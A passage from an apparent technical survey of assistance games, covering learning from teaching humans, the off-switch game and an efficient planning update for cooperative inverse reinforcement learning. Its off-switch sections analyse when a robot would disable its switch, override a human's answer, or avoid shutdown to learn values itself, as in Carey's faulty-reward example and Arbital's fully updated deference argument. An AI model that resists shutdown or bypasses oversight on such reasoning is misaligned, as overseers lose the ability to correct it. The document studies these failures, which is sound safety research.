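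Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the coloured-tile paths that Ho and colleagues had collected. Each robot had to pick the right objective out of the eight. The pragmatic robot did worse than the literal robot with people who were only doing the task, as the ranking would suggest. But it also did no better with people who were trying to teach (slightly worse, though not significantly so). The pragmatic robot had done better than the literal robot with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly.

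Part of the reason is that people differ. Only 70% of those asked to teach fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed. They acknowledge that this does not fully explain the result, since at 90% the pragmatic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one. The real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways nobody has identified, and the pragmatic robot was more sensitive to those departures.

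A blend of the literal and pedagogic models predicted people's moves far better than either did alone, yet a robot that used the blend was no better at naming the objective. Milli and Dragan prove with a small example that one model can be better than another at predicting actions from objectives and still be worse for inferring objectives from actions. They suggest improving the human's teaching, both by helping people to teach and by building robots simple enough that people can see how to teach them.

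## The off-switch game: when a robot gains by waiting for a human decision

In the off-switch game, the human only decides whether to let the robot go ahead, whereas in the office-supplies game she had to make things to send a message. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed the game to study the worry that machines with fixed goals might resist being switched off. A robot that has to fetch coffee can't do so once it is switched off, so it has a reason to disable its switch even if nobody gave it an instinct for self-preservation. The researchers ask whether a robot that is unsure of the human's objective has a reason to leave the switch alone.

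The robot is considering one action, which is worth U to the human. She knows U, and the robot has only a belief about it, so U does the work of θ. The robot moves first and has three options:

- act at once without consulting her, for a payoff of U;
- switch itself off, for a payoff of 0;
- propose the action and wait, in which case she either allows it (payoff U) or switches the robot off (payoff 0).

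Disabling the switch is one way of acting without waiting for the human. The switch can stand for any kind of veto. The 0 is only a reference point for the other payoffs.

### The incentive to wait

Let π(U) be the probability that she allows an action worth U. Waiting is then worth E[π(U)U] to the robot. Without waiting, the most it can expect is E[U] or 0, whichever is larger. The incentive to wait, Δ, is the difference:

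$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\} = \min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}[-(1-\pi(U))\,U],\ \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]\,\big\}.$$

The second form follows because subtracting the larger of two numbers from a third leaves the smaller of the two differences. Its first term is the robot's gain from waiting instead of acting, which depends only on the actions the human blocks. Its second term is the robot's gain from waiting instead of switching off, which depends only on the actions she allows.

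A rational human allows the action when U is at least 0 and blocks it otherwise. The first term then contains only harmful actions, and the second only useful ones. Write G for the expected benefit, Pr(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], and L for the expected harm, Pr(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]. Then

$$\Delta = \min\{L,\ G\}.$$

Neither L nor G can be negative, so the robot never does worse by waiting. If it assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, L and G are both positive and waiting is strictly best. This holds even for a robot that is 99% sure she will approve. The robot has no reason to switch itself off either. Earlier work by Soares and others tried to adjust a machine's goals so that it would accept shutdown, but at best this made the machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

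The proof assumes that she knows U. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a robot with information she lacks sometimes avoids shutdown in optimal play, even if she is perfectly rational.

### A player or a coin

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Then G is 7 and L is 6. The table also includes a case in which the robot models her decision as random, with a 70% chance that she allows the action whatever it is worth.

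| Robot's move | Payoff if the action is good | Payoff if it is bad | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a rational human | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Wait for the coin | 7 | −14 | 0.7 |

With the rational human the robot waits, and Δ is 6. With the coin it acts, because waiting would only add a 30% chance of being stopped from taking an action with positive expected value. If a coin allows the action with probability p, waiting is worth p × E[U]. Whatever p is, that is never worth more than the better of acting, which is worth E[U], and switching off, which is worth 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare being shut down at random like this to being struck by lightning.

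The rational human and the coin both allow the action 70% of the time, so a robot that tracked only how often each allowed it could not tell them apart. The robot gains by waiting for the human because she allows good actions and blocks bad ones.

She doesn't have to be strategic for the robot to gain by waiting. A robot with a fixed model of her would also wait, provided that in the model her chance of allowing the action depends on U. She moves last, she knows U, and nothing follows her decision, so her best choice doesn't depend on what the robot believes or expects. There is therefore no regress of beliefs about beliefs, and the players don't need a convention about what pressing the switch means. This is why a few lines of algebra solve this game, while the mug example had several equilibria.

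### How many mistakes the robot can tolerate

People sometimes block good actions and allow bad ones. If she makes the wrong choice with probability ε in either case, waiting in the example is worth 7(1 − ε) − 6ε = 7 − 13ε. This beats the 1 that the robot gets by acting as long as ε is below 6/13, or about 46%. In general,

$$\Delta = \min\{L,\ G\} - \varepsilon\,(G+L),$$

so the robot should wait when ε is below min{L, G}/(G + L). This limit is never above one half. It is close to one half in the example because the benefit and the harm nearly cancel, and even poor advice helps with a decision that close. If the action were good with probability 0.95, G would be 9.5 and L would be 1, and the robot would stop waiting once her error rate passed 9.5%.

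Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, let her two kinds of error occur at different rates and allow the robot any belief about U. They show that the robot's best move then depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the probability that she chooses correctly in each case. Their condition for preferring action to waiting contains a misprint. The correct condition is that the robot should act when the expected value of the good actions she would block exceeds the expected harm she would prevent.

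In the example, waiting is worth 3.5 to the robot if the supervisor stops every bad action but also half of the good ones. It is worth 4 if the supervisor allows every good action and half of the bad ones. Waiting is worth the same as acting without asking if the supervisor approves everything, and nothing if the supervisor blocks everything.

The five numbers are enough only if the human's error rate does not vary with the size of the stakes, although Wängberg and colleagues present their result as covering any human policy that depends on U. Suppose a good action is equally likely to be worth 1 or 19, and she blocks half of the small ones and none of the large ones. She is right about 75% of good actions, so the formula gives an average payoff of 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 when the action is good. The true average is 9.75, because the only good actions she blocks are worth 1.

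Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this pattern with a noisily rational human:

$$\pi(U;\beta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}.$$

In the off-switch game, a larger β means the human chooses more randomly, the opposite of its meaning in inverse reinforcement learning. In the worked example with β = 10, she allows the good action 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time, and waiting is worth about 4.4. With β = 50, she allows them 55% and 40% of the time, and waiting is worth 1.44. The robot stops waiting at a β of about 95, where her choices are barely better than a coin flip.

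If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Δ splits into two parts. For a normal variable U and a smooth function f, E[U f(U)] = μE[f(U)] + σ²E[f′(U)]. Substituting π for f in the definition of Δ gives

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C),$$

where C is the event that she overrules the robot's own best guess. The term on the right is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. In the term on the left, π′ measures how strongly her decision responds to the value of the action. The robot's uncertainty multiplies this response. If her decision does not respond to U at all, the left term is zero and waiting can't pay.

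Even with a rational human, the incentive to wait shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident. With μ = 10, Δ is about 3.96 when σ is 20, 0.83 when σ is 10, and 0.04 when σ is 5. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting for a rational human, and loses by waiting for a person who might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch, because the car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

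A designer might try to strengthen the robot's incentive to wait, Δ, by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this with a robot that receives a noisy signal of each customer's preference. Exaggerating the noise raised Δ, but the robot's average payoff was highest when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggeration reduced the payoff more when the robot had more actions to choose from, because a robot that gives too little weight to evidence about the customer's preference is bad at choosing which action to propose.

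### When the robot may ignore her answer

The incentive to wait resembles a theorem I. J. Good proved in 1967, that a person who maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before a decision. Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that a robot may not meet the theorem's conditions. It might give extra weight to the worst outcomes, as some decision theories recommend, and so avoid evidence that could mislead it. It might use ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones, which can also lead it to avoid evidence. Or it might doubt that it will update its beliefs correctly, which would be reasonable because exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general.

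This objection has little force against the game as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it. In that game, the human's decision takes effect automatically, so the robot doesn't need to update on it. Waiting for a rational human gives the robot U when U is positive and 0 when it is not. This is never worse than acting or switching off, so a cautious robot would also wait. The objection applies to a robot that hears the human's answer and then decides for itself what to do. Neth draws this distinction in a note.

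His second objection does apply to the original game. Suppose a robot is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and its belief about the booking's value is uniform between −10 and 90. Booking outright has an expected value of 40, while proposing the booking to a rational Alice has one of 40.5, because she turns it down in the 10% of cases where she would dislike it. G is 40.5 and L is 0.5, so the robot stops deferring once the probability of a misleading answer passes 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. Her answer might mislead because the microphone is bad, because she is lying, or because she is deceiving herself about what she wants.

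With a 2% error rate, deferring to her is worth about 39.7. Listening to her and then deciding is worth 40, because the robot would book no matter what she said. So the robot can meet every condition of Good's theorem, be willing to hear her answer, and still override it.

One reply is that the robot is right. If a trusted assistant is 90% sure that Alice will like the hotel, and a mistake would do her little harm, it should probably book. The reply is stronger when the possible harm is greater. If a disliked hotel set her back 300 on average instead of 5, L would be 30, and the robot would defer as long as her error rate stayed below about 43%.

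Neth grants that a robot with a reasonable prior can rationally refuse to defer. But the off switch was supposed to spare designers from specifying the objective correctly, and specifying the correct prior over objectives looks just as hard. He uses Stuart Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A robot that underestimates the probability that people would mind the colour calculates a small L, so it goes ahead without asking. Using 300 instead of 5 in the calculation helps only if the robot knows about the 300.

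### Preferences she cannot state exactly

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the robot its belief about U at the outset. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model how the robot forms that belief. The human first sends the robot a list of comparisons, such as that she prefers a risotto with 6.5 units of butter to one with 3.5. The robot fits a Gaussian process to them, a statistical model that estimates how much she likes each amount of butter and how uncertain each estimate is. It then compares a new recipe with her usual one and either makes the new one, leaves things as they are, or asks her.

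The main results carry over. The robot never loses by asking a rational human. If she makes random errors and the robot has no uncertainty, it never asks. If she errs and the robot is uncertain, whether it asks depends on how much she errs and how uncertain it is.

Benavoli and colleagues also consider penalising the robot for sending messages. A robot with no uncertainty then never asks, even if the human is rational, because it would incur a penalty for an answer it already has. An uncertain robot asks when Δ is larger than the penalty. With a penalty of 1, the robot in the worked example (Δ = 6) would still ask, but the hotel robot (Δ = 0.5) would not. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a person who values the off switch should not penalise the robot for messages.

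They criticise Wängberg and colleagues for modelling an irrational person as someone who minimises her own utility. With only two options the complaint matters little, because the wrong choice is also the worst one. In one version of their own alternative, the human can't distinguish two recipes whose values differ by less than some threshold, so she picks both. The robot's payoff from asking then becomes a pair of numbers, each reduced by a small penalty for her indecision. A robot with no uncertainty should not ask about options that are this close. An uncertain robot needs a rule for comparing a pair of payoffs with a single one, and the model does not determine which rule is right. The robot will ask less often if it uses the worse number in the pair than if it uses the better one.

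In another version the human has several utilities, and one option dominates another only if it is at least as good on all of them and better on some. Asking a rational human is then never a dominated choice for an uncertain robot. This guarantee is weaker than the original theorem's, because acting may not be dominated either, and then the robot has no rule for choosing between them. Benavoli and colleagues expect such a robot to defer more often, because several utilities are harder to estimate than one, but they don't prove it.

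They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons. The robot never deferred when it kept only its single best estimate of her utility, as an ordinary neural network would. It sometimes deferred when it used any of three methods that tracked uncertainty, and the three gave similar results. The theory already implies the first result, since a robot with no uncertainty never defers to a human who makes random errors. The similarity among the three methods is more informative, because it suggests that an easily computed approximation of the robot's uncertainty is good enough.

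### A robot with a faulty reward function

In all these versions, the robot's belief may be vague, but it includes the truth. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a programmer has made a mistake. The hidden θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe action is worth 1 to the human, and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 or −50. In one robot out of ten, a sign error makes this 2 + 52θ, so the robot expects the risky action to be worth 2 or 54 and takes it whatever the human recommends. In 5% of all cases, the robot has this error and θ is 1, so she loses 50. This lowers her average reward by 2.5, and no outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative however she plays.

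Adding an off switch partway along the risky course does not help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey. Her order to stop is evidence about θ, but the faulty robot calculates a positive payoff from continuing at either value of θ, so nothing it could learn about θ would make it stop. Its L, as defined above, is zero, and it has no incentive to wait. The theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues doesn't apply, because the robot's belief is wrong and more evidence will not correct it. Carey notes that an error in the prior could cause the same failure.

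If the designer hard-wires the robot to stop on command, the switch works again. The human first orders the safe course, then presses the switch if the robot starts the risky one. Sound robots then earn 1 and faulty ones 0, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot will bypass the switch if it can, because the human might press it.

Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down also fails, because robots that work properly would then shut down too and do nothing useful. A subtler scheme gives the robot exactly the reward it would have expected from carrying on, so that it is indifferent between the two. This works if bypassing the switch would slightly reduce the robot's reward, but fails if bypassing it would slightly increase the reward, for instance because the robot can use the switch's parts for something else.

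The natural reply to Carey is that the robot should have doubted its reward function as well as θ. Suppose the faulty robot in his example had assigned a 10% probability to the correct formula, and so 5% to the case in which continuing is worth −50. Carey assumes that people make the wrong choice less than 1% of the time, so an order to stop would raise that 5% to more than 80%, and the robot would stop.

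Carey answers that designers would have to make the robot uncertain about everything that could matter, and reasoning over all possible worlds and value functions is intractable. Real systems will use approximations, which can have bugs too. He discusses a safeguard by Milli and others, in which the robot obeys for a trial period and takes over only if its model has predicted the human's orders well. If the robot's software mistakenly treats two different actions as one, its predictions will seem perfect to it, and it may then perform the wrong action forever. If the right action was shutting down, the robot will never obey that order again.

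Carey would prefer a small, separately verified module that can stop the robot even when the rest of its software is wrong. He would also want the robot to have some slight reason to keep the module in place. He thinks it is feasible to describe such a system in the CIRL framework.

### When the robot can learn without her

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model is limited because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide. Suppose the robot in the worked example can find out some other way whether the action is good, giving up c in value to do so. Bypassing the human is then worth 7 − c, and waiting for her is worth 7 − 13ε. The robot waits for a perfect judge at any positive c, but it bypasses a fallible one whenever c is below 13ε, which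 is 1.3 at a 10% error rate.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. In its example, an AI is unsure which of three utility functions is correct and begins to act on the first. When it sees its programmers move towards the off switch, it concludes that the first is wrong and that the other two are equally likely. Suppose a compromise between those two would be worth 50 under either, while the humans, who know which is correct, would achieve 60 by themselves. Shutting down then looks better than pursuing the compromise. But the AI could also avoid shutdown, study the humans until it knows which function is correct, and then pursue that one more effectively than they could. If this is worth 100 before accounting for the effort of learning, the AI will resist shutdown unless that effort reduces the value by more than 40.

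The AI need not have learned anything yet to reason in this way. It only has to foresee that it could.

If we tried to block the plan by making the AI believe that it can't learn the answer from watching people, we would also remove its reason to defer, as Arbital points out. The AI defers because human choices track the correct objective, which also makes those choices evidence about it. If the AI's uncertainty has no connection with human behaviour and no observation can reduce it, the AI will maximise the average of the remaining objectives, as the robot did when it had to brew before seeing anything.

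The best answer to the objection is that avoiding the switch is harmful only if the AI ends up learning the wrong objective. If the true objective is among the AI's candidates and it interprets the evidence correctly, an AI that avoids the switch and finishes learning will go on to do what the humans want. They lose control, but by the model's standard they lose nothing else. Arbital accepts this. Designers who had a prior that reliably led to the right values would have solved the larger problem and would have little need for a switch. The objection is therefore aimed at the hope that uncertainty could protect people when the prior is wrong, which Carey also attacks.

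Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about human preferences but cares about only one of them, so it has no further use for people once they have told it their favourite colour.

The same article printed an exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who presses the objection, and Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper. Russell argued that having machines search for human values is real progress, just as writing an algorithm for square roots is progress over guessing the root of an enormous number. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves. But he replied that if the rule learns the wrong thing, the AI will pursue that, even if the rule was about humans.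 Russell also maintained that the AI would in the end allow shutdown, for the reasons in the original paper, since it starts from a weak prior and converges only gradually.

Their disagreement about shutdown depends on whether, when she reaches for the switch, the robot's belief still includes her real objective, and whether her decision is the easiest reliable evidence for the robot to get. Both conditions are plausible early in learning, when the robot has a weak prior. Once a robot has become confident in the wrong objective, it has little reason to wait for her, even though this is when she most needs the switch to work.

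## The kitchen game: reducing two players to one planner

The off-switch game ends with the human's decision, but in most shared work she acts, the robot responds and she acts again. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) studies a game of this kind, in which a human and a robot cook a meal from bread, meat and tomatoes. She wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes), and the robot doesn't know which. In each round, each player prepares one unit of an ingredient or waits, so each has four actions. Both receive 1 if they complete the meal she wants and 0 if they don't. The rules don't let her tell the robot which meal she wants, to reflect how hard people find it to specify their goals.

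A version with two rounds, which gives the players four moves in total, is small enough to work through by hand. Soup takes four moves and a sandwich takes three. We assume that a surplus ingredient ruins the meal, that the robot initially considers both meals equally likely, and that it begins by preparing meat, which both meals need.

Malik and colleagues first consider a human who acts as if she were alone. If she wants soup, she starts with any of the three ingredients at random, and if she wants a sandwich, she starts with bread or meat at random. A robot that sees her prepare bread should raise its belief that she wants a sandwich from 0.50 to only 0.60, because she starts with bread 1/2 of the time when she wants a sandwich and 1/3 of the time when she wants soup. Even if the robot always acts on its best guess, it picks the right meal only two times in three.

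In the reported optimal solution, she prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich. Waiting would waste time if she were cooking alone, but here it signals the robot to prepare one unit of bread while she prepares the other. Both signals are easy to interpret without prior agreement, because only soup needs tomatoes and, in two rounds, only a person who wants a sandwich has time to wait.

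With more recipes, ingredients and rounds, nobody can find such a pair of policies by inspection, and the search for one can be enormous.

### Why two planners are harder than one

Assistance games belong to a larger class of problems called decentralised POMDPs, or Dec-POMDPs. In a Dec-POMDP, several players share a payoff, but each receives its own observations and has to act on those alone. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, work out how hard the general problem is. (The paper first appeared in 2000.)

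Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the problem's description. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of that length, including ordinary MDPs. PSPACE sets the same limit on memory instead of time, and the known methods for its hardest problems take exponential time. POMDPs with a limited number of rounds are PSPACE-complete, which means they are as hard as anything in PSPACE. NEXP contains problems whose solutions can be so long that checking one takes exponential time.

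Bernstein and colleagues prove that Dec-POMDPs with two or more players are NEXP-complete, even when the game has fewer rounds than states. Because P and NEXP provably differ, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve Dec-POMDPs. A polynomial-time algorithm for POMDPs is very unlikely but has not been ruled out. Solving a Dec-POMDP probably takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

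The double exponential comes from the number of policies. A player who receives one of two observations in each of ten rounds has 1,024 possible histories by the last round. If she has two actions, there are 2^1,024 ways to assign an action to each of those histories, a number with 309 digits. A planner directing one player can work backwards and choose the best action for each history separately, which avoids searching through all of these. A planner directing two players can't do this, because the best action for one depends on what the other does after histories the first player never sees.

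Bernstein and colleagues prove their result with a tiling puzzle. The puzzle is to decide whether someone can fill an n-by-n grid with square tiles, given a list of which types can go next to each other and which type must go in the corner. The description can be much shorter than the solution. Twenty binary digits can specify a grid with a million squares on each side, or a trillion in all.

The puzzle becomes a game for two players. Each player sees one randomly chosen square of the grid and names a tile for it, without knowing the other's square or answer. The players lose a point if their answers could not belong to one valid tiling. For instance, if both have the same square, they have to name the same tile, and if their squares are neighbours, the tiles have to fit together.

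Players who are certain never to lose a point must have policies that encode a complete, valid tiling, because each sees only one square and doesn't know which square the other sees. So anyone who could quickly determine whether perfect play is possible could also quickly solve the tiling puzzle. If one player saw both squares, he could just name two tiles that fit together, without tiling the whole grid.

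The proof depends on both players having private information. In the kitchen game, only the human has any, because she sees everything the robot sees and also knows which meal she wants. This makes assistance games easier to solve than Dec-POMDPs in general, but the advantage disappears if the robot has private information too.

### An imaginary coordinator

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues exploit this one-sided ignorance with a method from control theory. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, introduce the method with a small example. Two players both see a shared signal, and each also sees a private one. Every signal is 0 or 1, and each player chooses between two actions. A strategy assigns an action to each of the four combinations of signals a player can see, so each player has 2⁴ = 16 strategies, and a full search covers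 256 pairs of strategies.

Suppose a coordinator sees only the shared signal and gives each player a prescription, a rule that assigns an action to each value of that player's private signal. Each player has four possible prescriptions, so there are 16 pairs. The coordinator can find the best pair separately for each value of the shared signal, 0 or 1, which takes 32 evaluations instead of the 256 in the full search.

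The coordinator adds nothing to what the players can achieve. Both see everything it sees, so each can work out what it would prescribe and follow its strategy without it. Conversely, the coordinator can reproduce any pair of strategies by prescribing the part of each strategy that applies to the signal it sees. Nayyar and colleagues prove that this equivalence also holds in games with many rounds, where the coordinator faces a POMDP. The players' private information is part of its hidden state, its actions are prescriptions, and its observations are what the players come to know in common.

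They contrast this with a method that improves one player's strategy at a time until neither player can do better alone. That method can stop at a poor equilibrium, like the one in the mug example where she always reaches and the robot always makes tea. The coordinator chooses both policies together, so it can't get stuck there.

In the kitchen, each round goes as follows.

1. The coordinator sees the ingredients prepared so far and all past actions, but not the meal she wants. It has a belief b(θ) about the meal.
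2. It gives the robot an action. It gives the human a rule δ from meals to actions, such as "tomatoes for soup, wait for a sandwich".
3. She looks up her own meal in the rule and does what it prescribes.
4. The coordinator sees her action and rules out every meal for which the rule prescribed something else:

$$b'(\theta) \;\propto\; b(\theta)\cdot \mathbb{1}[\delta(\theta) = a^H].$$

Under the rule in the example, seeing tomatoes proves that she wants soup. If the rule instead prescribed bread for both meals, seeing bread would leave the belief unchanged.

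The coordinator removes the circularity that made value learning a game. It chooses the human's policy in each round, so it always knows how to interpret her actions.

In a general Dec-POMDP, the coordinator's problem would still be huge, because its hidden state would include each player's private history. If each player privately observed one of four values every round, each would have more than a million possible histories after ten rounds. In an assistance game, θ is the only private information, and it never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the coordinator's hidden state therefore has only |S| · |Θ| possible values, one for each combination of a world state and an objective. With two meals, this doubles the number of states.

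The robot therefore does not have to remember the past in detail. The coordinator and the robot see the same things, so they have the same belief, and a POMDP planner needs only its belief. So there is an optimal policy pair in which the robot's action depends only on the current state and its belief about θ. If two sequences of events lead to the same ingredients on the counter and the same belief, the robot can treat them alike.

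The reduction assumes that someone can program both players in advance. Real people can't be programmed this way, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the solution might help train them to be better teachers.

The kitchen game shows how this assumption can fail. Under another optimal rule, she prepares bread if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich, and the robot adds tomatoes when it sees bread. If someone wanted a sandwich and started with bread, not meaning it as a signal for soup, the robot would still add tomatoes. The coordinator has no reason to avoid this rule, because in its model she always follows instructions.

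### What the coordinator still has to search

The coordinator has few hidden states but a great many actions. Its action is a rule for her together with an action for the robot, so the number of possibilities is

$$|\mathcal{A}^H|^{|\Theta|}\cdot|\mathcal{A}^R|.$$

With two meals and four actions each, this is 4² × 4 = 64. With ten meals, it is 4¹⁰ × 4 = 4,194,304.

Value iteration, the standard exact method for POMDPs, makes matters worse because it combines these actions into plans. A conditional plan σ = (a, v) consists of an action a to take now and a function v that gives the plan to follow after each possible observation. Value iteration starts from the last round and works backwards, at each step building all the plans that are one round longer. In the kitchen, the observation is one of her four actions. The coordinator has 64 plans for the last round. A two-round plan combines one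 of 64 actions with one of 64 plans for each of the four observations, so there can be 64 × 64⁴ two-round plans, or about 1.07 billion.

### Working out her reply

Malik and colleagues remove most of this search by planning only for the robot and computing how the human would respond. They do this by changing the Bellman update, the step in value iteration that calculates a plan's value from the values of the plans that follow it.

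Write α_σ(s) for the value of the robot's plan σ when the hidden state is s = (x, θ), where x is the ingredients prepared so far. Because the method works backwards, it already has the values of all the later plans when it evaluates σ. The plan also fixes how the robot will respond to each of her actions. She knows θ, so the value of each action to her is

$$Q_H(s,a^H,\sigma) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a^H,a^R)\;\alpha_{v(a^H)}(s').$$

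If she is rational, she picks the action with the highest value. The modified update is then

$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a^H} Q_H(s,a^H,\sigma).$$

In the two-round game, one robot plan begins by preparing meat. If the human's first action is to prepare bread or wait, the robot then prepares bread. If she prepares tomatoes, it prepares tomatoes too, and if she prepares meat, it waits. The table gives the payoff for each of her first actions, ignoring the discount factor and assuming she plays the second round well.

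| Her first action | Payoff if she wants a sandwich | Payoff if she wants soup |
|---|---|---|
| Meat | 0 | 0 |
| Bread | 1 | 0 |
| Tomatoes | 0 | 1 |
| Wait | 1 | 0 |

The update takes the largest number in each column. The plan is worth 1 for either meal, so no other plan can beat it. A coordinator would have tested all 16 rules for her against this plan and found the same answer.

This shortcut works with any number of meals because

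$$\max_{\delta}\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,Q_H\big((x,\theta),\delta(\theta),\sigma\big) \;=\; \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,\max_{a^H} Q_H\big((x,\theta),a^H,\sigma\big).$$

The left side is a search over complete rules, while the right side is a separate search for the best action for each meal. The two are equal because, once the robot's plan is fixed, what she would do if she wanted soup has no effect on the payoff when she wants a sandwich. With ten meals, the first search involves comparing 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 rules, while the second involves only 40 numbers. A planner can't optimize the robot's choices separately for each meal, because the robot doesn't know which meal she wants and has to use one plan for all of them.

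The difficulty was that her action for one meal affected its meaning for another. This dependence disappears because the robot's plan specifies a response to each of her *actions*, without mentioning beliefs. An action's meaning matters only when the algorithm compares complete plans. For example, the robot might respond to bread with bread under one plan, as if she had requested a sandwich, and with tomatoes under another, as if she had requested soup. The algorithm evaluates both plans and keeps whichever is better given the robot's belief.

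Malik and colleagues prove that the modified update still finds an optimal policy. The planner now considers only the robot's four actions, however many meals there are. The number of two-round plans falls from about 1.07 billion to 4 × 4⁴ = 1,024.

The update also weakens the assumption about programming the human. In the table, bread and waiting are equally good for a sandwich, and she can choose either because the robot responds suitably to both. She only needs to know how the robot will respond and choose well, rather than follow a prescribed rule. That is still a lot to require, though a manual or some practice with the robot might be enough.

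She doesn't have to choose perfectly either. If π_H gives the probability of each action as a function of the Q-values, the update becomes

$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{a^H} \pi_H\big(a^H \mid Q_H(s,\cdot,\sigma)\big)\; Q_H(s,a^H,\sigma).$$

This covers the noisily rational human, for whom a larger β means fewer mistakes, as in IRL. Suppose she has β = 2 in the first round of the example and makes no mistakes in the second. She makes a suitable first move 88% of the time if she wants a sandwich, because two of the four actions are suitable, and 71% of the time if she wants soup. The plan is worth about 0.80.

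The noisy version takes no longer to compute than the rational one. But it requires the right model of her mistakes, and it still assumes she considers the robot's future responses even when she makes mistakes.

### How much faster it is

Malik and colleagues timed the exact method with both updates on a version of the game with two ingredients, which gave each player three actions. They varied the number of possible recipes from two to six.

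| Recipes | Coordinator's actions | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 81 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | 243 | out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | 729 | out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | 2,187 | out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the modified update was about 3,500 times faster. With four or more, the standard update used up the computer's 16 gigabytes of memory. The growth in the number of plans explains this well. If the game has two rounds, going from two recipes to three raises the maximum number of plans by a factor of 81, from 27⁴ to 81⁴, and the running time rose by a factor of 89. Four recipes would bring the maximum to about 3.5 billion.

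Adding ingredients slowed both versions much more than adding recipes did. With three ingredients, the standard update had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. The modified update avoids work that grows exponentially with the number of objectives, but the robot's plan must still include a response to every action the human might take. With seven ingredients and two rounds, there could be 8 × 8⁸ plans, or about 134 million.

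For larger games, Malik and colleagues put the modified update into two approximate methods. One is point-based value iteration, which plans only for a sample of beliefs. They prove that its error shrinks in proportion to the largest gap between a belief that can arise in the game and the nearest one in the sample. Given an hour of computation, the standard and modified versions both reached the maximum value of 0.9025 with three or four ingredients. With five ingredients, the standard version scored 0, while the modified version still reached the maximum with up to seven. In a test with four recipes, the standard version scored 0.451 and the modified version 0.679. If the maximum was again 0.9025, these scores correspond to making the right meal half the time and about three quarters of the time.

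The other method, POMCP, builds a search tree by simulating random futures. With four ingredients, four recipes and 30,000 simulations, the ordinary version averaged 0.429 and the modified version 0.631. A third version, designed for teams whose members can see one another's actions, averaged 0.511. These averages have wide margins (±0.221 for the modified version), so this comparison is not decisive. The results are clearer with two recipes and six or seven ingredients, where only the modified version solved the games within 30,000 simulations.

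Malik and colleagues also tried a game in which a rover collects rocks on Mars. The human drives the rover for part of the day, and it drives itself for the rest without knowing which rocks she values. The other two versions of the algorithm ran out of memory once the rover could take more than one step per turn. The modified version solved a game with two steps each on a five-by-five grid, but took up to two hours.

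### What remains hard

One of the cooking games they solved had about 10 billion states, so the modified update can handle large problems. But it turns an assistance game into something like an ordinary POMDP, and Fisac and colleagues point out that POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, so a game with many rounds can still be too hard to solve.

The general problem is even harder when the number of rounds has no limit. Bernstein and colleagues cite a proof that infinite-horizon POMDPs are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can determine, for every such problem, whether some policy reaches a given value. This matters less in practice when later rewards count for less, because a planner can then ignore the distant future and lose very little. The result also concerns POMDPs in general, so it does not show that assistance games, where the only hidden quantity never changes, are undecidable.

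A POMDP with a single fixed unknown is not necessarily easier than other POMDPs of the same length. Fern and colleagues study hidden-goal problems in which the human's policy is given, so there is no game to solve. They prove that finding the assistant's best policy is still PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a predictable effect.

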